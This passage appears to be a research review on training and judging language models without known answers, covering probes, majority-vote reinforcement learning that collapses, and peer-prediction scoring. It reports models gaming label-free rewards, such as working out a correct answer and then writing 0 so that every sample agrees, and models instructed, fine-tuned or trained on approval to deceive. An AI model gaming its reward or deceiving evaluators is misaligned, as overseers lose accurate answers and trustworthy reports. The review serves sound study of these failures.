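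*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying. A probe trained on all five types and sycophantic lying together did well on every one. So a general truth direction existed, but training on the narrower labels didn't find it. Probes transferred to and from sycophantic lying substantially better in pretrained models than in chat models, so easy-to-hard probes may do worse on the models people use.

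Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on checkable tasks will carry over to vague tasks that people judge badly. Models trained heavily on maths and code also write well, which some people take as evidence that it does carry over. Bowkis and colleagues argue that direct feedback on writing or similar tasks explains the improvement better, because people can judge writing reliably.

A combination of consistency and imperfect labels worked much better when the labels came from the target task. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents search for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. They measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. On a dataset of chat preferences, the best existing method they tuned by hand closed 23%. One of the agents' methods closed 93%:

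1. Train a CCS probe on the strong model, and use the weak model's labels to decide which way round to read it.
2. Fine-tune the strong model on the weak labels, favouring examples where the probe and the weak label agree.
3. Adjust the model further so that it prefers the same response, with high confidence, whichever response comes first.
4. Repeat with 16 random starting points and combine the predictions.

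This is the strongest result for a hybrid, but ground truth guided the search. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct answers. The researchers tried another of the agents' methods, which had closed 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data. It improved accuracy by only half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

### Failures that nobody would notice

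A developer with only unlabelled data would have missed most of these failures, because a probe that follows political leaning can still have an excellent training loss. Canavan and colleagues call this silent failure. In their example, a developer uses unsupervised elicitation to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice, and an inadequate detector could appear to work until it failed catastrophically.

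Developers could expose such a detector by checking a sample of its cases against trusted answers, but the method is most useful where nobody can supply those answers. Developers therefore have to judge the method by its results on other datasets, and the researchers recommend datasets that share the difficulties of the intended use. They add that passing their own tests wouldn't be enough, since real tasks may present unforeseen difficulties.

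These tests could also lose their value as people train against them. In the comments on *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a reader worried that developers would apply the smallest fix that solved the latest benchmark, such as adding training data about the weakness it tested. A reply proposed a higher standard, that a technique should solve most of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting differences between the tests and reality.

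Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that fine-tune the model or consistency checks more sophisticated than those in CCS and bootstrapping, so their results don't rule out better methods. They suggest that a user with imbalanced data could ask the model directly for rough labels and use them to resample the data into balance, though a distracting feature could corrupt those labels too. They also didn't consider models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

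### Other measures of truth-seeking

Without correct answers, other signs of poor reasoning might still give a warning. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* (2026) identifies seven behaviours that count against truth-seeking and tries to measure each of them:

| Behaviour | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Concealing conceptual confusion | Ratings from a language model that uses a debate format |
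| Over-optimising for acceptability, for example by avoiding anything that might offend | The same kind of ratings |
| Parroting common wisdom | The same kind of ratings |
| Confirmation bias | Whether a model's initial belief predicts how its reasoning will change that belief |
| Latent sycophancy | Whether reasoning gets worse when the user supports a wrong answer |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Mutual predictability, as in ICM but for free-form answers |
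| Lack of predictive power | Whether an answer helps another model predict outside information, such as search results |

The test for confirmation bias checks whether a model regularly becomes more confident in whatever it already believed. That pattern shows bias because an ideal reasoner who is 70% sure of a claim may become more or less sure after thinking about it, but shouldn't be able to predict which. The test doesn't require the correct answers.

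The measure of predictive power failed because different predictor models disagreed and the results did not correlate with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Mutual predictability correlated strongly with those ratings, even after the researchers controlled for answer length and style. But the ratings measure people's preferences rather than the truth of the answers.

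To make a model's answers more consistent, the researchers then had it answer a set of questions and repeatedly replaced each answer with one the model wrote after seeing all the other questions and answers. This form of bootstrapping favours answers with high mutual predictability. It reduced over-optimisation for acceptability, apparently more with further rounds, but did not improve the other behaviours.

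Training on one measure rarely helped with the others. It was useless or harmful in about half of the tests on a different measure or subject. Training for consistency on conceptual questions did reduce conceptual confusion, which was one of the few clear successes. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, was the only intervention that helped robustly across the measures. The researchers describe the study as preliminary and don't know whether the language model's ratings would still match human judgement if a model were trained to maximise them.

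None of the training set-ups in these transfer tests made forecasts of real events more accurate, but reinforcement learning on the actual outcomes did. Training for accurate forecasts also made the models' answers more consistent.

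## Training runs that reward agreement with the majority

In the self-labelling experiments, some models collapsed when they kept relabelling their own data, and fixing the labels at the start prevented the collapse. Majority-vote reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers to relabel the data at every step, so each update to the model can change the labels that determine the next reward.

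In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed this as test-time training, where a model trains on the questions of a test without seeing the answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same procedure on ordinary training sets. Each step of their version goes like this:

1. Take 16 problems and have the current model write 32 solutions to each.
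2. Find the most common final answer to each problem, ignoring solutions without a readable answer.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
4. Subtract the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem.
5. Make solutions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions to a problem give 12 as the answer. Each of those 20 gets 1 − 19/31, or about 0.39, and each of the others gets −20/31, or about −0.65. The update therefore makes 12 more likely whether or not it is right. If all 32 solutions agree, each gets zero and the problem stops contributing to training.

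This is output agreement with 32 reporters, with no deduction for matches across different problems. Related methods skip the vote and reward the model's confidence, for example by giving a higher reward when entropy is low. Entropy here measures the model's uncertainty about the next word and is zero when the model is certain.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the majority-vote reward carries no more information about correctness than the samples do, and points out that the reward discards everything about the minority answers. Yet Zuo and colleagues found that training could make a model more accurate than the majority vote it learned from, and nearly as accurate as one trained on correct answers.

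One reason is that many rewards are right even when the most common answer is wrong. For example, three of ten solutions might share a wrong answer, while one is correct and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The vote then wrongly rewards the three and wrongly denies the correct one, but it correctly gives nothing to the other six.

### Early gains

Shafayat and colleagues used majority-vote training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. With each of three training sets, peak accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems was about double the starting level. With two of the training sets, the peak matched that of training on correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, majority-vote training reached about 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers gave.

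Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, report similar gains with other models. They trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions:

| Model | Test | Before | Majority vote | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 72.4% | 79.8% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GSM8K | 27.8% | 89.8% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AMC | 20.9% | 49.1% | 54.2% |
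| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | 39.2% | 46.8% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 65.7% | 78.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AMC | 10.5% | 20.5% | 22.1% |

The largest gain in the table probably reflects better answer formatting and has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72% on MATH500 but only 28% on GSM8K, whose problems are easier, so it more likely formatted its GSM8K answers badly than failed to solve the problems. A majority vote among readable answers is a good way to teach formatting.

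Some models also improve with labels that are mostly wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. So a rise in these models' accuracy is weak evidence that the reward tracked truth.

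When Rahman and colleagues replaced all the correct answers with majority votes, only the maths-specialised Qwen models improved reliably. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths while its training reward went up. Zhang and colleagues achieved gains with the same model, so this decline isn't inevitable, but the two teams used different problems, and results with majority voting can depend heavily on when training stops.

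### Collapse onto one answer

On DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps. Its reward then jumped towards the maximum while its accuracy on the held-out tests fell sharply. After 1,200 steps, it answered every problem with 1, preceded by a few incoherent words. For example, it answered 1 when asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, but the correct answer is 8. Training on correct answers kept improving the model over the same period.

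The collapse doesn't always destroy the reasoning. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, and majority voting helped at first. By step 846, the model was still reasoning towards the right answers but then writing 0 as its final answer. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a given concentration, it correctly worked out 0.2 × 342 = 68.4 grams, then answered 0. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Every solution agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward. Zhang and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained with majority voting, which worked out that a sum was 142 and then wrote 0.

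If every other solution ends in 0, a single solution that ends in a different answer, such as 68.4 grams, gets no reward, so always writing 0 is an uninformative equilibrium. Agreeing on the right answer would get the same reward as agreeing on 0, but when the model tries to solve hard problems, its solutions don't all agree. If only 40% of them share the most common answer, the average reward is 0.40, and switching to 0 on every problem raises it to 1.

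People playing a peer prediction game have to find such an arrangement and coordinate on it. But in these runs one network produces all the solutions, so a change that makes one solution more likely to end in 0 tends to make the others more likely to end in 0 too.

Confidence rewards can fail in other ways. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the DAPO problems:

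| Reward | What it pays for | How the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high joint probability for the whole response | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low uncertainty about each next word | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log probability per word | Repetitive text |

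The short answers arise because each added word lowers the joint probability. Ten words with a probability of 70% each have a joint probability of 2.8%, while a hundred words at 95% each have 0.6%. Averaging over the words removes this advantage, but the model can then raise its score by adding words that are easy to predict, such as repeats of words it has just written.

### Amplifying the first preference

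He and colleagues argue that all these rewards sharpen the model, meaning that they make it more confident in what it already preferred. Their main theorem covers majority voting on a single problem. The training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model before the update, so a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best possible update changes it to

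p′ = p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and shrinks every other answer by the same factor. Suppose β is 1, and a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time:

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

Real training moves only part of the way at each step, so it takes longer. By the theorem, the model still ends up putting all its probability on its first majority answer, provided that this answer stays in the majority and each update makes it more likely. Training therefore helps only if that answer is right, and otherwise entrenches the mistake.

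He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

However, the theorem doesn't explain the collapse. If each problem settled on its first majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would end at the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote, which is normally higher than that of a single sample. For the model to end up answering 0 on every problem, many of its first majority answers have to change, and the theorem assumes that they don't.

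In He and colleagues' runs, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of solutions per problem and strength of the KL penalty, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

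The starting model affected how long this took. With majority voting, a Llama base model failed by step 40 and a Qwen one by step 200, while a Qwen model that had already learned from another model's reasoning stayed accurate throughout. He and colleagues found that the time to collapse correlated strongly, across seven models, with how much a model gained from ordinary reinforcement learning, and they suggest using it to predict that gain. They describe this measure as needing no ground truth, but identifying collapse requires the correct answers, because they define it as the point where less than 1% of rewards match those that the correct answers would give.

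### Small training sets

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems, from 32 to 16,384. Every run had 600 updates of 32 problems each, so the model saw the smallest set 600 times and the largest barely more than once. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but with 512 or more, the model always eventually gained reward without being right. Repetition can't be the cause of this collapse, since the runs with the most repetition were the stable ones.

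Their explanation is that a model can earn the reward on a few problems by memorising an answer to each, without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Consistent with this, training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point, in KL divergence, as training on 32.

This makes test-time training fairly safe, because most tests are small. A run on 40 competition problems improved and then levelled off. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on a test of 30 problems, though the final majority vote was only modestly better than the starting model's.

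In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems picked because its initial majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority labels was correct, but accuracy on two other sets of problems still rose.

Sharpening may explain the improvement. Training on wrong answers can make the model more decisive in general, which helps on other problems where the answer it already prefers is right. In a smaller test, the researchers trained on each of six problems whose highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, and the model learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. The model may also have learned better formatting. Either way, the improvement can't have come from true labels, so better test scores don't show that a label-free reward was right about the problems it scored.

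### Why more problems can cause collapse

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) explains the effect of dataset size using a simplified setting in which a model answers yes/no problems. The model answers "yes" to a problem with probability p. Training samples three answers, rewards those in the majority and adjusts the logit z = log(p / (1 − p)).

Each rewarded "yes" pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 − p, and each rewarded "no" pushes it down in proportion to p. The average effect of two-to-one votes is zero, because those for yes and those for no cancel out. Only unanimous votes are left. Three yeses occur with probability p³ and three noes with probability (1 − p)³, so the average change, or drift, is

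F = p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The drift is positive when yes is more likely than no and negative when yes is less likely, so each problem moves towards its current majority answer. This is the sharpening He and colleagues describe. The drift peaks at about 0.096 when p is 0.79, then weakens as p rises because the model is already nearly certain.

Now suppose that many problems share one parameter, v, which moves all their answers in the same direction. In a language model, this could be a general preference for short answers or for the number 0. The logit of problem i is

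zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone and λ is the strength of the shared coupling. Half of the problems start with a logit of 0.5, which is a 62% chance of yes, and the other half start at −0.5.

While the two halves balance, their effects on v cancel, but random sampling will eventually disturb the balance. If a small shared push moves the logits to 0.6 and −0.4, the problems leaning towards yes drift up at 0.067 and those leaning towards no drift down at 0.047. The difference pushes v further towards yes, which increases the difference. If the logits had started at 2 and −2, the same push would have caused a net drift back towards no, because drift weakens with confidence once the logit's magnitude exceeds about 1.32 (p = 0.79 on the yes side).

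The shared push therefore has only a limited time to grow. It grows while the problems are uncertain and shrinks once they have made up their minds. With N problems, each one gets only a share 1/N of the training, so it takes N times as long to become confident. The shared parameter receives updates from all of them and doesn't slow down. By the time the problems reach a logit of 1.32, the push has grown by a factor of e^Λ, where

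Λ = λ² × N × ln(0.096 / F)

and F is the drift at the start. For a starting logit of 0.5, F is 0.058 and the logarithm is 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, the shared push grows by a factor of about 1.7 with 100 problems, 13 with 500 and 170 with 1,000.

In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely once Λ reached about 2.6. The critical number of problems is then

2.6 / (0.1² × 0.514) ≈ 506

In the simulations, the critical number was 536. Above it, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer. Below it, training only increased confidence in each problem's own answer.

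The agreement between 506 and 536 is weak evidence, since Ding obtained the 2.6 by fitting the same simulations. The closeness of both figures to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues first saw collapse also means little, because nobody has measured the coupling in a language model. Doubling the coupling to 0.2 would cut the critical number to about 126, and changing the starting confidence moved the critical number between 189 and 8,740.

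The stronger evidence for the theory is how the threshold moved. It fell roughly with the square of the coupling, as predicted, and a sixteenfold increase in batch size raised it only 2.2-fold. In runs that started with logits of 1.4 or more, the answer did not change on any problem, even with much longer training.

### Tests in a small network

Ding then trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. After briefly training them on correct answers, Ding used only majority votes as the training signal.

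In one design, Ding removed the shared direction by running the network on the digits, running it again with the two halves swapped, and subtracting the second output from the first. Any bias towards "yes" appears in both outputs and cancels. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse, at least in this network.

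Like language models, ordinary networks collapsed more often when there were more training problems and when the starting model was less confident. In one set-up, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more.

The theory was much worse at predicting which ordinary networks would fail. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before reinforcement learning and used them in a simulation. The simulation correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse for 71% of the 154 combinations of network, settings and dataset size. Always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. The simulation ranked the riskier runs above the safer ones, but mainly because it distinguished the networks without a shared bias from the others.

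The theory mostly erred by predicting too few collapses. One network started out so confident that the theory predicted practically no growth in the shared push, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The theory erred partly because the couplings change during training. In some networks, becoming confident about one problem at first made the network more confident in each of the other problems' own answers, which protects against collapse, but this effect faded within one pass through the data. The couplings changed little in the ordinary networks, so their extra collapses remain unexplained. Ding didn't test any pretrained language models.

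### Preventing every answer from being the same

One remedy is to reward variety in the answers across problems. Ding added a bonus for the entropy of the pooled answers, which is highest when half the answers are yes. The majority vote makes the answers to each problem more predictable, while the bonus keeps the overall mix of yes and no balanced. Together they resemble peer-prediction payments that subtract the agreement expected by chance.

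In the simple model, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus. With a bonus weight of at least 0.5, none of 24 runs collapsed, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The networks gave confident, balanced answers that followed some pattern other than the correct one, and no simple feature of the digits matched those answers more than 58% of the time.

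The networks had converged on a cue that varies from item to item, like the graders who agree on essay length. Real networks have many such cues available, which the simple model leaves out. The bonus also relies on the true answers being balanced.

### Slowing the feedback loop

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of a majority vote into sampling noise and bias. Sampling noise occurs when a small group of samples happens to favour an answer that the model doesn't generally prefer. Bias occurs when the model's preferred answer is wrong.

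Drawing more samples reduces the noise but makes the bias worse. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority of three samples is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 15 is right 79% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, these figures are 35% and 21%. Wang and colleagues say that bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so their method addresses only the noise. It makes smaller updates on problems where the vote is unreliable, and it matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 settings.

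*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) takes a similar approach. It rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and otherwise relies on penalising answers that are probably wrong. This should help with weak or accidental majorities, but a mistake the model makes nearly every time would still produce a strong consensus and be rewarded.

Another option is to fix the labels before training. Shafayat and colleagues computed the majority answers once, with the starting model, and then trained on them. Training was much more stable and about as effective. Answering 0 to every question no longer earns a high reward, because the starting model's majority answer is rarely 0. However, the labels can't improve, so every initial mistake stays in the training set.

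Zhang and colleagues' *Co-rewarding* takes its majority labels from a slow teacher, a second copy of the model. After each training step, the teacher's weights move about 1% of the way towards the model's at first, and almost not at all by the end. Qwen3-4B-Base trained on DAPO reached 91.9% on GSM8K with the slow teacher and 64.1% with ordinary majority voting. Updating the teacher also worked better than leaving it fixed. With Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 88.4% to 94.0%.

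The slow teacher stayed stable in all the reported runs, but those lasted only about 300 steps, while He and colleagues' best majority-vote settings stayed stable for about 1,000. If the model and its teacher both came to answer 0, their answers would still agree. The evidence so far shows that a slow teacher delays collapse considerably, but not whether it prevents collapse.

In the other version, a separate model paraphrases each problem, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. This penalises answers that depend on accidental wording, but not misconceptions that survive rewording, and a model that always answers 0 still gets the full reward. Training with paraphrases was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO.

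Much of the paraphrase method's benefit may simply come from having more training problems. After training on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 93.7% on GSM8K with the paraphrase method, 93.5% with ordinary majority voting on the originals and paraphrases together, and 89.8% with ordinary voting on the originals alone.

Training on easy problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO where the starting model's votes were most concentrated, which they could identify without knowing the correct answers. The model didn't collapse in three passes through this subset, and it did about as well as one trained on the whole set with correct answers. In a closely related run that selected easy problems by actual accuracy, the reward soon reached about 0.9, which left little more reward for the model to exploit with further training. They don't rule out collapse with more training.

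This fits Ding's finding that confident models resist a shared push. But choosing problems by agreement also selects those on which the model is confidently wrong, and the vote can't be used to tell how many there are.

### Adding information about truth

Early stopping is the simplest remedy that uses correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. This was close to the best stopping point for all the other tests. A few labels can therefore preserve the early gains. However, early stopping doesn't improve the majority-vote reward itself, and the held-out problems have to resemble the ones that matter.

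Correct answers can also help before the voting begins. Rahman and colleagues first trained a Llama base model on 43,500 worked solutions, keeping only those with correct final answers, so the model had already learned from checked answers when majority voting started. It then improved when rewarded for agreeing with the majority, and improved more if it had first been trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Training it on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't produce the same benefit. They think the worked solutions helped because the model's reasoning then supported its answers.

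*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which training rewards a wrong answer because it is the most common one, which increases its majority in the next round. Checking answers with a tool during training can break this cycle, because the tool's result doesn't depend on how many samples agree.

He and colleagues regard such outside checks as the most promising way to continue past the limits of self-agreement. Tests can check a program, and a proof checker can verify each step of a proof, however advanced the model that wrote them. He and colleagues also include rewards for predicting existing text, which come from outside the model but train it to match what people wrote, including their mistakes.

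Their own experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 97 from 25, 4 and 3 (25 × 4 − 3). Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The model wrote a solution and then judged whether it was correct, and that judgement served as the reward. This worked much better than rewarding low entropy. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking and the reward became less accurate. The reward's accuracy then recovered, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising.

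The experiment shows that asking a model to check an answer can be a better signal than asking it to repeat one, on a task where checking takes one line of arithmetic. It doesn't test outside verification, because the model was its own judge. Even on this task, the untuned base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

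## Peer prediction tried on language models

A majority-vote reward can be maximized by giving the same answer to everything, but later peer-prediction methods give no reward for doing so. Several teams have now used these methods to score or train language models. The guarantees may not carry over, because language models often share training data and some are copies of a single network, whereas human participants are separate individuals with their own experience.

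### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

In the most thorough attempt, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give several models the same question and use three roles:

- The *source* is the model that earns the score.
- The *target* is another model that answered the same question.
- The *expert* is a separate and possibly much weaker model that predicts the target's answer.

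The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, before and after seeing the source's answer. The source earns

score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the target answered Canberra. A weak expert gives that answer a probability of 0.2. If the source also said Canberra, the expert's probability might rise to 0.6, and the source scores log (0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If the source said Sydney, the probability might fall to 0.1, and the source scores log (0.1/0.2), or −0.69. Each participant serves as both source and target for every other participant, and its final score is its average score as a source.

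Real answers are several hundred words long, and the probability covers the whole text, so the score depends much more on the reasoning than on the final answer. The expert also receives three earlier questions with both models' answers, so it can learn how the two usually relate.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share a prior about how often each combination of answers occurs. Under this assumption, honest answers and predictions form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. The proof works like the one for mutual-information rewards, and relabelled answers can again get the same reward as honest ones. An answer counts as honest if it is the one the model privately arrived at, whether or not it is right.

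Models trained on different data won't share a prior exactly. Theorem 2 allows their beliefs to differ, provided that everyone's prior is an independent draw from one distribution and that two quantities have upper limits. I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can change the probability of another's. L₀ limits how far two priors can differ on the probability of an answer. Both are on a logarithmic scale. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can then gain more than ε by departing from honesty alone, as long as the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

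16 (I₀ + L₀) / ε × log [(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ]

where |A| is the number of possible answers.

For a question with four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,470 participants and as many experts when ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05, and I₀ and L₀ are both 1, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 2.7. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it gives about 1.6 million of each. Smaller pools may still work, because these numbers are sufficient but not necessary. But the theorem offers little support for experiments with four participants and one expert.

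### Restoring a model trained to deceive

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including maths, medicine and law. Qiu and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To produce training data to repair this model, they had four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answer the questions and told one of them to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, as measured by peer prediction.

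This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than using a model's grades to choose the preferred answers, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

However, three of the four copies were honest, and their answers kept the training anchored to truth. As long as the scores singled out the odd answer, most of the preferred answers would come from an honest copy. The same training made little difference to an ordinary Llama model, so the method restored accuracy the model had lost and added hardly any more.

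Qiu and colleagues also take the recovery as evidence that the score withstands optimisation. But they scored all the pairs before this training began, so the model could not search for answers that would exploit the expert. Majority-vote training was also much more stable when the labels were fixed in advance.

### Why a weaker expert can do better

The researchers tested peer prediction for evaluation, not training, by measuring how well the scores distinguished honest and deceptive versions of the same model. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times its size. Judges that graded answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Weak experts also scored well against a model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval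 and that had learned to mislead without being told to.

A weak expert relies more on the source's answer than a strong one does. In the Canberra example, the honest and misleading answers earned scores 1.79 apart. A stronger expert might already give Canberra a probability of 0.90, and the source's answer might move this only to 0.95 or 0.85. The two scores would then be 0.11 apart, and other differences between the texts could easily outweigh that.

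The advantage of weak experts is a problem if the goal is to find correct answers. In another test, with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness turned negative for the largest experts:

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model grading answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
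| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no label, but that can explain only a small part of the shortfall. If half the answers were right and a normally distributed score separated them perfectly from the wrong ones, the correlation would still be about 0.8. The mismatch also can't explain the negative correlations.

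Scores and accuracy correlated better when averaged over whole subjects, at 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by trying several on a few tasks with known answers. That is a sensible use of ground truth, but those tasks have to resemble the ones without known answers.

### When deceivers are no longer a minority

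The theorems cover the case where only one participant is dishonest. In an appendix, the researchers varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama 3.1 8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better than the honest ones. The deceivers had all followed the same instruction to give false but convincing answers, without agreeing on a particular lie.

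A 360-million-parameter expert did better. Honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also tested how a participant's score would change if only that participant switched between honesty and deception. With the small expert, honesty scored higher overall, even when most of the others were deceptive.

Qiu and colleagues also ran the method with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, to check that it doesn't just reward resembling the majority. Weak experts again did well. In another test with only one honest and one deceptive copy of a model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models, and on more than half in almost every pairing.

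The theory doesn't explain that last result. If an expert's probabilities are consistent with one another, the score is the same in both directions:

log Pr(t | s) − log Pr(t) = log [Pr(s, t) / (Pr(s) × Pr(t))] = log Pr(s | t) − log Pr(s)

Two participants should therefore always tie. The honest copy's advantage must come from real experts departing from this ideal, perhaps because they already find true statements more plausible. If so, some of the method's success comes from the expert's knowledge, and the method may fail on questions where the expert shares the common mistake.

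### How often models share mistakes

If two models give the same wrong answer, each answer predicts the other very well. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that when several models got a question from the MATH benchmark wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Chance can't explain this, because a maths answer can be almost any number. Easy mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of two, probably explain some of it. The sample was small, since each model's most common answer was wrong on only 5 to 33 of the 128 problems.

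The researchers also gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models agreed more often than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the highest score was 0.35. The scale corrects for a shared preference for one letter, such as A, so the models must have been reacting to the strings in similar ways.

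Peer-prediction payments would reward this. If all four letters were equally common, the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule would pay such a pair 0.35 × 0.75, or about 0.26 per string. Honest reporters who were right 80% of the time earned 0.18 in the earlier yes/no example. The models already share an irrelevant cue of the kind Gao and colleagues warned about.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled 125 answers per question, 25 from each of five models, on four sets of yes/no questions. None of the methods they tested for combining the answers was consistently more accurate than a single answer, and on forecasts of events after the models' training, all of them did about as well as guessing. The models were better at predicting how other models would answer than at identifying the truth. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes answers more random, changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of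 cases.

Agreement between models is much more useful on problems where they make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one strong model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and agreement across several models determined which one to use. This beat a majority vote among the candidates by up to 20 percentage points, and it did better on every reasoning benchmark that models hadn't already nearly solved. The paper attributes the gain to the models' different errors, and also measures a floor of shared errors that limits how much consensus can help.

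### Bayesian truth serum as a way to combine votes

Prelec's truth serum favours answers that are more common than respondents predicted, so it should help when an informed minority knows the truth and expects to be outvoted. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested it with four language models on 871 code-review items. Every variant was less accurate than a plain majority vote. The difference was about one percentage point but statistically significant, and a smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

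Liu gives three reasons why the original assumptions fail:

- The theory needs observations that are independent once the truth is fixed, and models with largely shared training data tend to make the same errors.
- The payments are meant to influence people who want to earn more, and these models weren't trying to earn anything.
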